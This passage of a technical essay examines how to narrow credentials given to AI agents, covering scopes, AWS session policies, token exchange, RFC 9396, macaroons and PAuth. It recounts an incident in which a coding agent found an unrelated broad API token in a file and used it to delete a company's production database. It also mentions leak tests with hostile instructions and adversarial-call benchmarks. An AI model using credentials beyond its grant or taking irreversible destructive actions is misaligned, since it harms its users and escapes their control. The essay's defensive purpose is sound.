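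If the mailbox and the blog belong to different vendors, neither vendor's documentation can show that one agent has access to both. Whoever configures the agent can see this in its list of tools and grants, and should review the whole list whenever they add a tool or grant. They can also test for leaks by putting a made-up secret phrase in the mailbox, giving the agent ordinary and hostile instructions, and searching its output for the phrase. Finding the phrase proves that data can leak, but not finding it is only weak evidence of safety, because a different instruction might succeed.

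### When access changes or outlasts its approval

An audit of a credential can become outdated when defaults change. Sentry's older scope system gave every user read-only access unless they chose more. According to a more recent description from Sentry, software that signs in to the hosted MCP server directly with a Sentry token gets all active skills by default. Someone who signs in this way expecting the old default could give an agent more tools than they intended.

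The Sentry token still provides protection, because the MCP server sends it with requests to Sentry's API. If the token has only read scopes, Sentry should refuse a write whatever tools the server offers. But if the token allows writes and its owner relied on the server's default to prevent them, nothing else would stop the write. The owner can easily find a change of defaults by comparing versions of the documentation, or by listing the agent's tools before and after an update.

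Access can also continue after a user believes they have ended it. Composio warns that deleting a connection on its platform doesn't guarantee that the token stops working at the service that issued it. Its attempts to revoke tokens failed for fewer than 5 per cent of connections. For example, Google may refuse to revoke a valid token through the usual method if an administrator approved the application for the organisation. The administrator then has to remove the application in Google's settings.

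An auditor who checks only Composio's list of connections could therefore conclude that an agent has lost access to a mailbox even though a copy of its token still works. The service that issued the token is the better place to check.

The hardest failure to rule out is a service that accepts requests it should refuse according to its documentation. Reading the documentation can't reveal the mistake, and testing can reveal it only in the methods the auditor tries. By Xu's count, more than 23,000 Google methods should refuse a token that has only `cloud-platform.read-only`, and nobody outside Google is likely to test them all.

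It makes sense to test the methods that could do the most harm first, using valid arguments and a test account that contains nothing of value. A refusal that names the missing permission is good evidence that the service blocked that method on that day. If the request succeeds, the auditor should immediately raise the ceiling and report the problem to the provider, which can check its code for similar errors and its logs for anyone who has already used them.

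## How are credentials narrowed, and which consequences does each restriction remove?

An owner can narrow a token that can do too much by limiting the methods it covers, the data it reaches, the services that accept it, or how long it works. Each limit removes some consequences and leaves others, so a restricted key may still allow the one action its owner fears. Appwrite, a platform for building applications, uses the two most common limits. Scopes define what an application may do, and the user chooses the projects in which it may do it.

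### Limiting the methods

Stripe's restricted keys limit which methods can be used on each type of record, but they don't restrict access to individual records. A key with Write permission on customers can correct one customer's address or delete every customer in the account.

Some vendors now offer separate permissions for single actions that used to require much wider access. In January 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a permission that lets a token log users out without broader write access to the organisation's settings. A security tool can therefore log out a stolen account without being able to change the login rules. It could still log out the whole staff by mistake, but they could log in again.

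GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens have a separate permission for a repository's contents, with a read-only level that the `repo` scope lacks. A tool that looks for bugs in private code therefore no longer needs permission to change it.

| Job | Fine-grained permission | What else the token can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read private code | Contents, read | Copy everything in the repository, including any passwords in it |
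| Edit files | Contents, read and write | Delete files, merge other people's proposed changes |
| Change a repository's settings | Administration, read and write | Add collaborators, delete the repository |

The permission in the middle row allows both file deletions and forced pushes, unless a repository rule blocks forced pushes. A deleted file stays in the project's history, so anyone with a copy of the repository can restore it. A forced push replaces a branch's history and can be much harder to repair.

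A read-only token can still expose any data it can read, but the service can sometimes limit what is readable. Railway, a company that hosts programs and databases, lets customers seal a stored secret. Builds and deployments still receive the value, but nobody can read it through the dashboard or the API, so a thief can't use a stolen token to get it that way.

### Limiting the data and the environment

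A fine-grained GitHub token covers the repositories of one user or organisation, and its owner can restrict it further to chosen repositories. If someone steals a token restricted to two repositories, they can't use it to access other private repositories. They can still do everything the token permits in those two, and they can read public repositories, as with any fine-grained token.

Developers usually keep at least two copies of a system. Customers use the production environment, and the staging environment is for trying out changes. A token that works only in staging removes the worst consequences of a mistake without removing any methods. According to Railway's *Public API*, customers can create three kinds of token in its dashboard:

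| Token | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access, in all workspaces |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project |

None of the three limits methods. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to a workspace administrator's access.

Limiting a token to one environment can keep a mistake in staging from affecting production. In the forum post *Help! prod project accidentally deleted*, Railway customer aqlong describes a clean-up function in the staging system that deleted any project the staging database didn't list as active. Staging and production shared one API token. The production project wasn't on staging's list, so the function deleted it, for the second time that day. If the function had used a project token for staging, Railway should have refused the request. The function would still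 have chosen the wrong project, but only test data would have been at risk.

### Cutting down a role at Amazon

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can limit methods, data and time together. A company defines a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. When the program requests credentials for that role, it can attach a session policy, which narrows the role's permissions for that session only.

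Suppose a tool tidies up draft reports in S3, Amazon's file storage. The role allows every S3 method on all the company's files. The program that starts the tool attaches this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-reports/drafts/*"
  }]
}
```

If R is the set of calls that the role's own policies allow and S is the set that the session policy allows, the session can make only the calls in

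R ∩ S

The tool can read and delete drafts, and AWS refuses everything else. A careless session policy can't add permissions to the role, because the role and the session policy must both allow a call. Permissions attached to the data itself are an exception. If a storage bucket's policy grants access to this particular session by name, that permission applies even though the session policy doesn't include it.

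Whether the tool can destroy a draft depends on S3 versioning, a setting outside the policy that keeps old versions of files. With versioning on, an ordinary delete hides the file but keeps the earlier version, and permanently removing that version takes a separate permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. An auditor could then class `s3:DeleteObject` as allowing only reversible changes. With versioning off, files deleted using that permission can't be restored.

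The agent also must not have access to the program that attaches the session policy. If the agent can request the role directly, it can omit the policy and receive all of R.

### Limiting which service accepts the token

An access token normally works for anyone who holds it. If an application sends the same token to two services, a dishonest operator of one can use it at the other.

RFC 8707, a 2020 standard called *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, lets an application name the service it wants to call by putting the service's address in a `resource` parameter when it requests a token. The authorisation server can then mark the token as intended for that service, and any other service should reject it. MCP requires clients to send this parameter and MCP servers to accept only tokens issued for them. It also forbids an MCP server from passing the agent's token on to the service behind it.

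Marking a token for a particular service removes the consequences of using it elsewhere. It doesn't limit what the token can do at that service, so a mail token marked for Gmail can still send mail.

Narrowing a credential also works only if the services that receive it check its limits. In October 2026, an attacker broke out of the isolated area where Railway builds a customer's software and took a credential belonging to the build servers. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway meant this credential to authorise only completing builds, but Temporal, the system that scheduled the build tasks, treated its holder as a trusted client. The attacker used it to read the histories of other builds, which included some secrets that customers had passed to them, and also obtained a copy of Railway's source code.

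That copy helped the attacker find further weaknesses, and the whole attack exposed secrets from at most 1.85 per cent of workspaces, about 100,000. Better checking by Temporal wouldn't have stopped the initial theft, but it would have blocked that way of reaching the build histories. The same credential could also fetch snapshots of code in normal use.

The build histories contained one well-restricted kind of credential, a GitHub token that each build used to copy the customer's code. Each token could only read a single repository, so a thief could have used it to copy that project but not to change anything. The histories also contained the customers' own secrets, each of which gave full access to its account.

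### Exchanging a token for a weaker one

Sentry's MCP server, in its older design, kept agents read-only with its own filter while holding a token that could write. Token exchange offers an alternative. RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), defines how a program swaps one token for another:

1. The intermediary sends the user's token to the authorisation server. It names the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs, such as permission to read error reports.
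2. The authorisation server checks the token and decides whether this intermediary may make the exchange.
3. It returns a new token, which can have fewer scopes, work at only one service and expire sooner.
4. The intermediary calls the service with the new token.

The service then enforces the narrower scopes itself, as Sentry would with Redpanda's read-only token. The new token can also identify the user and the program acting for them, so the service can log which changes the agent made.

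The standard lets the authorisation server decide what the new token permits, so an auditor has to check the tokens it issues. The original token normally remains valid after the exchange. Narrowing works only if the component exposed to the agent receives the weaker token and can neither read the original nor request another exchange.

### What a short lifetime limits

Railway issues OAuth access tokens that expire after one hour. A short lifetime helps most with harm that grows with each call. If a service accepts at most r calls a minute and a token lasts T minutes, its holder can make at most

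n = rT

calls. On Railway's Pro plan the limits are 50 requests a second and 10,000 an hour. Someone with a one-hour token can therefore make 10,000 requests, and shortening the token's life to one minute would reduce that to 3,000. If each request sent an unwanted email, the shorter lifetime would spare 7,000 people.

A short-lived token that permits deleting a database can cause the same loss as a long-lived one. Deletion takes a single irreversible request, which an agent can send within any token lifetime long enough for useful work.

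Expiry gives better protection against a token that someone finds later. Once a token forgotten in a settings file has expired, it no longer works, whatever its scopes. Until then, expiry doesn't reduce the damage that a call with the token can do.

An access token's stated lifetime can also understate how long an application keeps access, because many applications hold a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens after the first expires. When a Railway user revokes an application's access, its refresh tokens stop working at once, but an access token it already has may work for up to an hour, and an attacker who is still connected could use it during that time.

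Giving a token a short lifetime also does little to limit it if it can create a long-lived one. In the forum thread *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*, Railway's support bot says that OAuth tokens can't create project tokens, whatever their scopes, because a project token would remain valid after the user revoked the application. A bot's answer is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one is consistent with the failed call that the developer had reported.

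### Asking for more access when a call needs it

An application that asks for every scope at the start will hold permissions that many users never need. MCP's specification (in the version of November 2025) describes how a client can begin with a small grant and extend it:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses with status 401 and points to a document about its authorisation. It can also name the scopes needed to begin. Railway's MCP server starts in this way.
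2. The client sends the user to the authorisation server with those scopes. The user approves, and the client receives a token.
3. The agent works with the tools that the token covers.
4. The agent calls a tool that needs more. The server refuses with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the names of the scopes required.
5. The client asks the authorisation server for a new token with those scopes, and the user can approve or decline.
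6. If the user approves, the client repeats the call. It should give up after a few failed attempts.

A user who only ever asks for summaries would never reach step 4, so nobody could use their token to delete anything.

The benefit depends on the server naming scopes in step 1. If it doesn't, the client should, under the specification, fall back on the server's list of supported scopes, and the user may be asked to approve all of them at once.

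Approving the request in step 5 is also a poor substitute for approving the call itself. The user sees the name of a scope, perhaps with a sentence of explanation, and the new token covers every later call in that scope. Someone who agrees to let an agent delete one old test file may have agreed to all its future deletions. If a person needs to check each deletion, the application has to ask separately each time.

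### Issuing a key and testing it

Suppose a company wants an agent to look for bugs in two private repositories and open an issue (a report on the project's page) for each one it finds. Someone can create and maintain its key as follows:

1. **List the methods.** The agent has to read files and create issues.
2. **Choose the grant.** On GitHub, this is read access to contents and write access to issues, for those two repositories only. Write access to issues also lets the agent edit and close existing ones, which people can undo. Where several minimal grants would do, the choice depends on which leftover power matters less.
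3. **Issue the key.** Set an expiry date, store the key where only the tool can read it, and note what it is for.
4. **Test it.** In a test account with the same settings, confirm that the agent's own calls work and that the most harmful forbidden calls fail.
5. **Record use.** Keep the service's log of which methods the key calls.
6. **Remove what is unused.** Reduce the grant, then repeat step 4.

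The tester should first make the forbidden call with a key that has broader permissions, confirm that it succeeds, restore the test data, and then repeat exactly the same call with the restricted key. Without this comparison, the tester could mistake a failure caused by a misspelled repository name for one caused by the restriction. The two can look the same on GitHub, which responds to requests for a private repository outside the grant as if the repository didn't exist.

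A test script can also misreport whether a call was refused. When a token lacks permission, Railway's GraphQL API returns status 200, which normally means success, and puts the message "Not Authorized" in a list of errors. A script that checked only the status would report that the forbidden call had worked. An invalid argument produces a different error, which doesn't show that Railway would have refused a valid request.

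The length of the log matters in step 6 because a job that runs once every 90 days has only a one in three chance of appearing in a 30-day log. If someone removes the job's permission because the log doesn't show it being used, the job will fail the next time it runs. That may be tolerable for a reporting job, but it probably isn't for one that renews a security certificate. AWS can draft a policy from up to 90 days of recorded activity, but a person still has to identify jobs that run only at the end of the year.

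The log also records the agent's mistakes. If an agent has deleted something it shouldn't have, a policy built automatically from its activity will allow it to do so again. Someone should compare the methods the agent used with the list from step 1 and investigate any that aren't on it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database at Railway.

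The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is where Railway stores a database's files. It searched for an API token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a `volumeDelete` request. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses at which customers reach a service).

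Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had reserved, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails.

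Railway agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab, who works there, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the deletion immediately. He adds that it was an account token, the broadest kind.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of an earlier action is weak evidence of what led to it, but Railway's design makes that mistake easy. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in a particular environment, and the agent's request named a volume but no environment.

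### Did a suitable narrower token exist?

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that "the right scope existed", but that the page for creating tokens didn't make clear which one to pick.

A Railway project token works in only one environment of one project, so Crane is wrong about environments and resources. He is right about operations, since none of the tokens from Railway's dashboard could manage domains without also allowing other methods.

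It isn't clear whether a project token could have done the job. Railway's *CLI*, the documentation for its command-line program, recommends project tokens for "project-level actions" and lists the command for adding a custom domain, but doesn't specify which token that command needs. Railway's *Manage Domains with the Public API* shows how to add and delete domains through the API, but doesn't specify which token is needed either.

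In the forum thread *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, seanbnu reports that the custom-domain command failed while deployments and logs worked. Another user, who doesn't work for Railway, replied that project tokens can't attach custom domains because this requires account permissions, and guessed that seanbnu's software had picked up a project token. This is only a hint that project tokens have this limit, but anyone with a test project could check by running the command with a project token.

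Either answer weakens Railway's claim. If project tokens can't manage domains, the narrowest dashboard token for the job was a workspace token, which could also have deleted the production volume. If they can, PocketOS would presumably have needed a project token for production, because customers use its domains there. Nothing in the documentation suggests that such a token can change a domain but not delete a volume. A project token would have protected the company's other projects, but probably not this database.

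User roles might have given PocketOS a better option. An account token can do only what its user can do, and Railway's Editor project role lets a user deploy software and change settings but not take destructive actions such as deleting a service. PocketOS could have created a second user with that role and used that user's token. A forum reply in *API Token Read Only Access* (mariocodesforfun) suggests much the same method. Anyone relying on it would first have to test whether an Editor can add a domain and whether Railway stops an Editor from deleting a volume.

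### Read-only access to Railway

Since the deletion, other customers have asked how to keep agents from damaging production. In August 2026, dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none. That is true of dashboard tokens, but Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists the read-only OAuth scopes `workspace:viewer` and `project:viewer`, and the user chooses which workspaces or projects they apply to. An agent with `project:viewer` could inspect a project, and Railway should refuse its attempts to change anything.

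The easiest route for an agent gives it much more access. Railway recommends its command-line program for coding agents running on a user's own machine. According to the source code of version 5.6.1, from 2026, the program requests `workspace:admin` and `project:admin` when the user logs in. Railway doesn't raise anyone above their existing role, but a founder who logs in this way has probably given the agent a founder's access.

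Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, partly because it has a fixed set of tools, and concludes that an agent using it can't go rogue. This is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the API. The PocketOS agent wrote its own API request, and it could have done the same with an MCP server installed if the account token was still in a file it could read.

### Which restriction would have saved the database?

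| Restriction on the token | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Domain methods only | Yes, but Railway didn't offer it |
| Reading only | Yes, but the token couldn't have managed domains |
| One workspace | No, if it was the workspace that held the production project |
| Staging environment only | Probably, though the token couldn't have managed production domains |
| Production environment only | Probably not |
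| One receiving service | No, because the agent sent the token to the right service |
| One-hour lifetime | Yes, if the token had expired before the agent found it |

The staging row includes "probably" because of how Railway identifies volumes. One volume can have instances in several environments, so a tester should create a volume with instances in both staging and production, then try to delete it with a staging token.

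The lifetime row depends on when PocketOS created the token, which Crane doesn't say. If it was created weeks earlier, a one-hour lifetime would almost certainly have made it useless to the agent. But a script that had to manage domains every day would have needed a new token each time, and the agent might have found a way to get one.

Exchange and progressive requests would have helped only if they had kept the account token off the machine. If a separate program had held that token and given the domain tool a weaker one in exchange, the agent could have found only the weaker one. A progressive request would have prompted Crane before the agent's own connection gained the power to delete, but the agent didn't use that connection.

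A token that covers only the domain methods fits best, because it would have prevented the deletion while still allowing the job. Crane asks for such tokens. Where a vendor doesn't offer them, the practical choice is to keep the broad token off any computer where an agent can read files. A limit on arguments, such as a list of test volumes that a token may delete, could be narrower still.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

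At the time of the deletion, Railway customers had 48 hours to recover a volume deleted in the dashboard, but couldn't recover one deleted through the API. Railway had documented this difference, and PocketOS wasn't the first customer to lose a volume this way. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a deletion on 13 April 2026, a Railway employee told the customer that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

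Information Age reports that Crane later announced that Railway had restored PocketOS's more recent data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Deletion through the API had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

Despite this recovery, the original call still counts as irreversible for an approval policy. PocketOS couldn't restore the data on its own, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still hadn't told Crane whether anyone could. To classify the call as reversible in advance, a company would have had to rely on a backup it couldn't see.

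Railway then changed the API. According to Railway (2026), from the week of 1 May, volumes deleted through the API are also removed only after 48 hours. Abdelwahab says that Railway now delays deleting the backups as well. No scope changed, and the same account token can still call `volumeDelete` on the same volumes, so its footprint is unchanged. But the owner now has two days to undo the call, which was previously irreversible.

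The two-day delay before a deletion becomes final leaves time to recover the data, but it doesn't prevent disruption to the business in the meantime. If an agent deletes a database on a Friday afternoon, the rental counters may have no booking records on Saturday morning unless someone notices and restores it overnight. When akkyman5051, in *ACCIDENT*, asked Railway to restore a service deleted in August 2026, Railway's support bot replied that the restoration window had passed.

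People also have to know that they have 48 hours to undo a deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept trying to delete a volume because it still appeared in the list after the API reported it deleted. The response didn't mention the 48 hours. An agent that deleted a production volume by mistake would receive the same response, and neither the agent nor a person reading its log would learn from it that the deletion could still be undone.

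Before counting `volumeDelete` as reversible, an auditor should delete a test volume through the API, restore it, and check that the data and backups are intact. The auditor can also try to end the delay early with the same token, since an agent could do that too. Wiping a volume needs a separate test because the announcement of the delay mentions only deletion, and Railway still warned in August 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

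## Can a credential limit the amount, the recipient and the purpose of a call?

Limits on methods and data can determine whether an agent may make payments from an account, but they usually don't limit how much it pays or to whom. Suppose an account holds $5,000 and its owner asks an agent to pay Bob $100. The greatest possible loss depends on what else the token restricts:

| Token allows | Most that could go to the wrong person | Payments needed |
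|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | $5,000 | 1 |
| At most $100 per call | $5,000 | 50 |
| At most $100 in total | $100 | 1 |
| At most $100 in total, only to Bob | Nothing | None |

The cap on each call does little by itself. If the balance is B, the cap is c and the agent makes n payments before someone stops it, the greatest loss is

min(B, nc)

A per-call cap therefore gives the owner time to notice, but doesn't guarantee that any money will be left.

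Even with the strictest token, Bob could receive his $100 before he finishes the work, or after the owner has already paid him in cash. But the owner knows the worst case before the agent starts, so they can reasonably approve the payment in advance, much as with the pre-approved budgets Waghmare and Sufi suggest.

A total is harder to enforce than a per-call cap because it requires a running count. *AgentCap* (2026), a proposed authorisation system for agents, uses a signed token that names one action, one resource and an initial number of calls. The signature prevents the agent from changing that number but can't show how many calls remain, so a gateway keeps count and checks it before each call. With a cap of $100 per call, a limit of one call would limit the total to $100.

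Counting calls is harder when agents share work. *AgentCap* lets an agent pass a token to another agent if the new token's budget is no larger than the original's. With only that condition, an agent with one call left could give one call to each of two helpers, so the gateway would have to count both calls against the same budget.

### Amounts that nobody knows in advance

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that more detailed scopes can't solve this problem. A scope authorises a method, such as making transfers, while the user wants to authorise a specific call, such as sending $100 to Bob. A bank could offer a scope for transfers of up to $500, but it would need a huge number of scopes to cover every combination of amount and payee.

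That part of the argument applies only to scopes that a vendor names in advance. A single field for the maximum amount would replace a whole list of such scopes. The stronger objection is that nobody knows some values when the user sets the task. If someone asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account, the right amount depends on the balance Citi later reports, and Chase has no trustworthy way to find out what Citi reported.

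Sharma and colleagues also reject asking the user to confirm every call. They expect people to tire of checking account numbers and intermediate results and switch on automatic approval. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on users.

PAuth, the proposed alternative, treats the user's task itself as the authorisation, for example, "If my Citi balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

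1. The user signs the text, so the agent can't alter it. Software sends it to the servers, along with descriptions of the available tools.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Chase never runs this program.
3. Ordinary code extracts the parts that determine the transfer, including any conditions. The result, called a slice, describes the call that Chase should expect.
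4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records which request produced the number.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000, divides it by four and compares the result with the requested amount.

In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```
balance = Citi.getBalance(me)
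require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from=me, to=Citi, amount=balance / 4)
```

If the agent requests $301, or $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user whether to allow it. Only step 2 depends on a language model's judgement. If the model's program breaks the rules of the restricted language, Chase lets the model try again up to twice, and if those attempts also fail, it authorises nothing for that task.

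### The 634 blocked calls

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. Most are based on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for attacks on agents. After replaying a correct run of each task, they sent a total of 634 calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition.

PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without asking the user anything, and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. The results were the same when the tools ran as separate servers that exchanged envelopes over a network. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and every server has to pay for its own translation.

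"Blocked" here means the server asks the user for permission. The benchmark therefore shows that PAuth can detect a wrong payment, but not how often a real user would refuse it. PAuth has an advantage over confirming every call, because a user who rarely sees a prompt may read it more carefully.

The wording of the 100 accepted tasks had also been refined. One original task was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The refined version gave her name, her email address and the two channels. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 tasks and prompted the user about the other 29.

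Outside a benchmark, someone has to refine the task in this way. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent first look up missing details, add them to the task and highlight them for the user to confirm. If an attacker has changed an email address in a file the agent reads, the user has to notice the change, because PAuth would otherwise enforce delivery to the attacker's address.

Some tasks can't be fully specified in advance. If a user asks an agent to reply to a customer, no server can calculate what the text should be. PAuth treats anything a language model produces during the task as unpredictable, so sending it triggers a prompt.

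### What PAuth has to trust

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the server's model translates it correctly. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful, but one of the published examples looks wrong. In it, a user who has moved house wants to change a standing order so that rent goes to a new landlord. The slice requires an existing scheduled payment to the new landlord. Unless the test data already contained that landlord's account, the bank would find no match and ask the user about a legitimate change.

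An error like that only means an extra prompt for the user. Sharma and colleagues argue that most translation errors will be like this, because a wrong slice would let a harmful call through only if it happened to match an attacker's account number or amount. But a missing condition can let a harmful call through without any such coincidence. In one shopping task, the agent should buy the cheapest item only if it costs under $80. If the translation left out the limit, the bank would accept a payment for a $200 item.

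PAuth also assumes that each server reports its own data truthfully. In another shopping task, the agent pays the cart total, and the user sets no maximum. A dishonest shop could inflate the total, and the bank would accept the payment because the shop had signed the total. An ordinary spending cap is worth having even with PAuth because it would limit this loss.

It is less clear whether an agent could repeat a payment. The paper says that no permission remains once the task is done, but the check it describes accepts any call that matches one of the task's rules and has no step that marks a rule as used. None of the benchmark's three kinds of adversarial call repeats a correct payment, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a compromised agent could pay Bob $100 fifty times.

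Adoption may be the hardest requirement. A service can install PAuth on its own, and one that doesn't goes without its checks. But Chase can verify that an amount is a quarter of the Citi balance only if Citi signs the balance. Each server also sees the text of the task, so a bank could learn what the user asked the agent to write to a doctor.

### Naming the payment in the OAuth request

An existing standard already lets an application request permission for one particular payment. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, add a field called `authorization_details` to OAuth. Based on their payment example, a request to pay Bob could look like this:

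```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00"},
  "creditorName": "Bob",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "..."}
}]
```

The bank's authorisation server shows the user this payment and asks for consent. Its payment service then enforces what the user approved. The user has to trust both parts of the bank, but a user who reads the consent page doesn't have to trust the agent. Whether the token works for one payment or several depends on how the bank defines `payment_initiation`, because the standard leaves that to each service.

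Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known when the user consents and that each call needs its own permission. A task with many calls would therefore bring back the repeated confirmations they want to avoid. In their benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks need at least three calls, and 26 need at least five.

The best reply is that most of these calls don't need individual consent. In the moving-house task, the agent must also update the user's address and refund $10 to a friend. The model's program makes six calls, but three appear to be look-ups, which an agent could make with an ordinary read scope. It would then know all the values for the address change, the new standing order and the refund, and could request authorization for all three together, since RFC 9396 allows several entries in one request.

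The agent can also continue with other parts of the task while it waits for the user's consent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a method in which the agent sends its request to the user's login provider, which prompts the user on another device, such as a phone. RFC 9396 allows payment details in this kind of request.

The standard is also more flexible than the objection implies. Each service defines its own fields, so a bank could accept a maximum amount instead of an exact one. The bank can also fill in details while the user is giving consent. For the refund, the bank could show recent incoming payments and let the user pick the one to return, so the agent wouldn't have to supply an account number.

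PAuth still has an advantage when the value depends on data from another company. With RFC 9396, a compromised agent could ask Chase for $400 and falsely claim that this was a quarter of the Citi balance. The user would have to notice the false claim on the consent page, while PAuth would detect it automatically.

For an auditor, the main difficulty with RFC 9396 is that services can define these fields differently. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, so a program can't tell which one allows less without knowing each service's rules. The standard also doesn't specify how a service should describe its fields to applications. Developers currently depend on separate agreements for this, so Zehavi (2026) proposes machine-readable descriptions in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. An earlier version of Zehavi's draft also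 lets a service refuse a call and return the exact details the application should request.

### Adding conditions to a token

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. Its conditions can limit the arguments of a request. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons for cloud services (*Macaroons*, 2014). They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a code that nobody can compute without the key.

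Suppose a bank issues a macaroon for transfers, using a secret key K. A trusted program on the user's side adds two conditions before giving it to the agent:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 100")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "recipient = Bob")
```

The agent receives the token's name, both conditions and s2. To remove the condition about Bob, it would need s1, which it can't work out from s2. It can add conditions by using s2 as the next key. When the agent requests a payment, the bank starts from K, recomputes the codes and checks both conditions against the request.

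The bank enforces the limits, but the user also has to trust the program that adds them. That program starts with the broader token, so the agent must not be able to read its files.

Sharma and colleagues object that a macaroon's conditions are fixed when someone passes it on and can't refer to a later calculation. But the trusted program could wait for the Citi balance, divide it by four and then add the condition `amount <= 300` without asking the user or the bank. The user would then be trusting the program to do the calculation that PAuth leaves to Chase.

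In this example, `amount <= 100` is still a per-call cap. A condition can also require proof from a third party, such as a service that tracks spending. Birgisson and colleagues describe using such proofs to check that a user is logged in or that an abuse-detection service has approved a request. To limit total spending, the bank would also have to prevent the agent from reusing a proof.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons for groups of agents that pass work to each other. They report that adding a restriction to a macaroon was about 30 times faster than exchanging a token through OAuth. But the agent's owner can use macaroons only if the service accepts them. Madden (2024), in slides on combining macaroons with OAuth, lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

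### A proxy that holds the broader key

If a bank offers only a plain transfer scope, the owner can put a proxy between the agent and the bank. The proxy holds the bank token, which the agent never receives, and makes a payment only if it meets the owner's limits.

The proxy works without any changes by the bank. It can keep a running total across several banks and refuse a payment instead of asking the user. Sharma and colleagues recommend a proxy for less sensitive websites that don't adopt PAuth themselves, but point out that security then depends on the proxy.

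Researchers have proposed several versions:

- In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), a signed permission lists the arguments that an agent may use with a tool, and a separate layer checks them before each call.
- In *AI Identity* (2026), a vault holds the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. The vault then makes the call itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call.
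- In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model can only propose a payment. A separate program carries it out after receiving a signed token tied to that exact action, a maximum and a record of the budget.

The bank accepts any request that the proxy's token covers, so that token carries all the usual risks of an upstream credential. Someone who breaks into the proxy can use it without the $100 limit. The proxy must also interpret each request as the bank does. If it treats "10000" as cents and the bank treats it as dollars, the proxy will approve a $10,000 payment as if it were $100.

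Some requests don't contain the value that the proxy has to check. The Gmail function at the beginning sends only a draft's identifier, so a proxy that restricts recipients would have to fetch the draft first. The agent might change the recipients after the check but before the email is sent. *Insuring Every Action* addresses this problem by recording the data behind each approval and rejecting the token if that data has changed. For email, it would be simpler for the proxy to send the exact message it checked, using a method whose request includes the recipients.

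| Mechanism | Who enforces the limit | What else the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| PAuth | Each service | The task's wording, each service's model and data |
| RFC 9396 | The service | The user's own reading of the consent page |
| Macaroon | The service | The program that adds the conditions |
| Proxy | The proxy | The proxy's storage of the key, and the absence of any other route |

For a single payment to a known person, RFC 9396 seems the best choice where a bank supports it, because the bank enforces the limit and the user sees the amount and payee. For most other services, a proxy is the realistic option because the owner can set one up without the vendor's help.

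### Can a service check the purpose?

A token can include a purpose, but the service often can't check it. The payment example in RFC 9396 has a field for the payment reference, and *AgentCap*'s token includes the agent's declared intent. A bank can confirm that a payment has the reference "October rent", but not that the recipient is a landlord.

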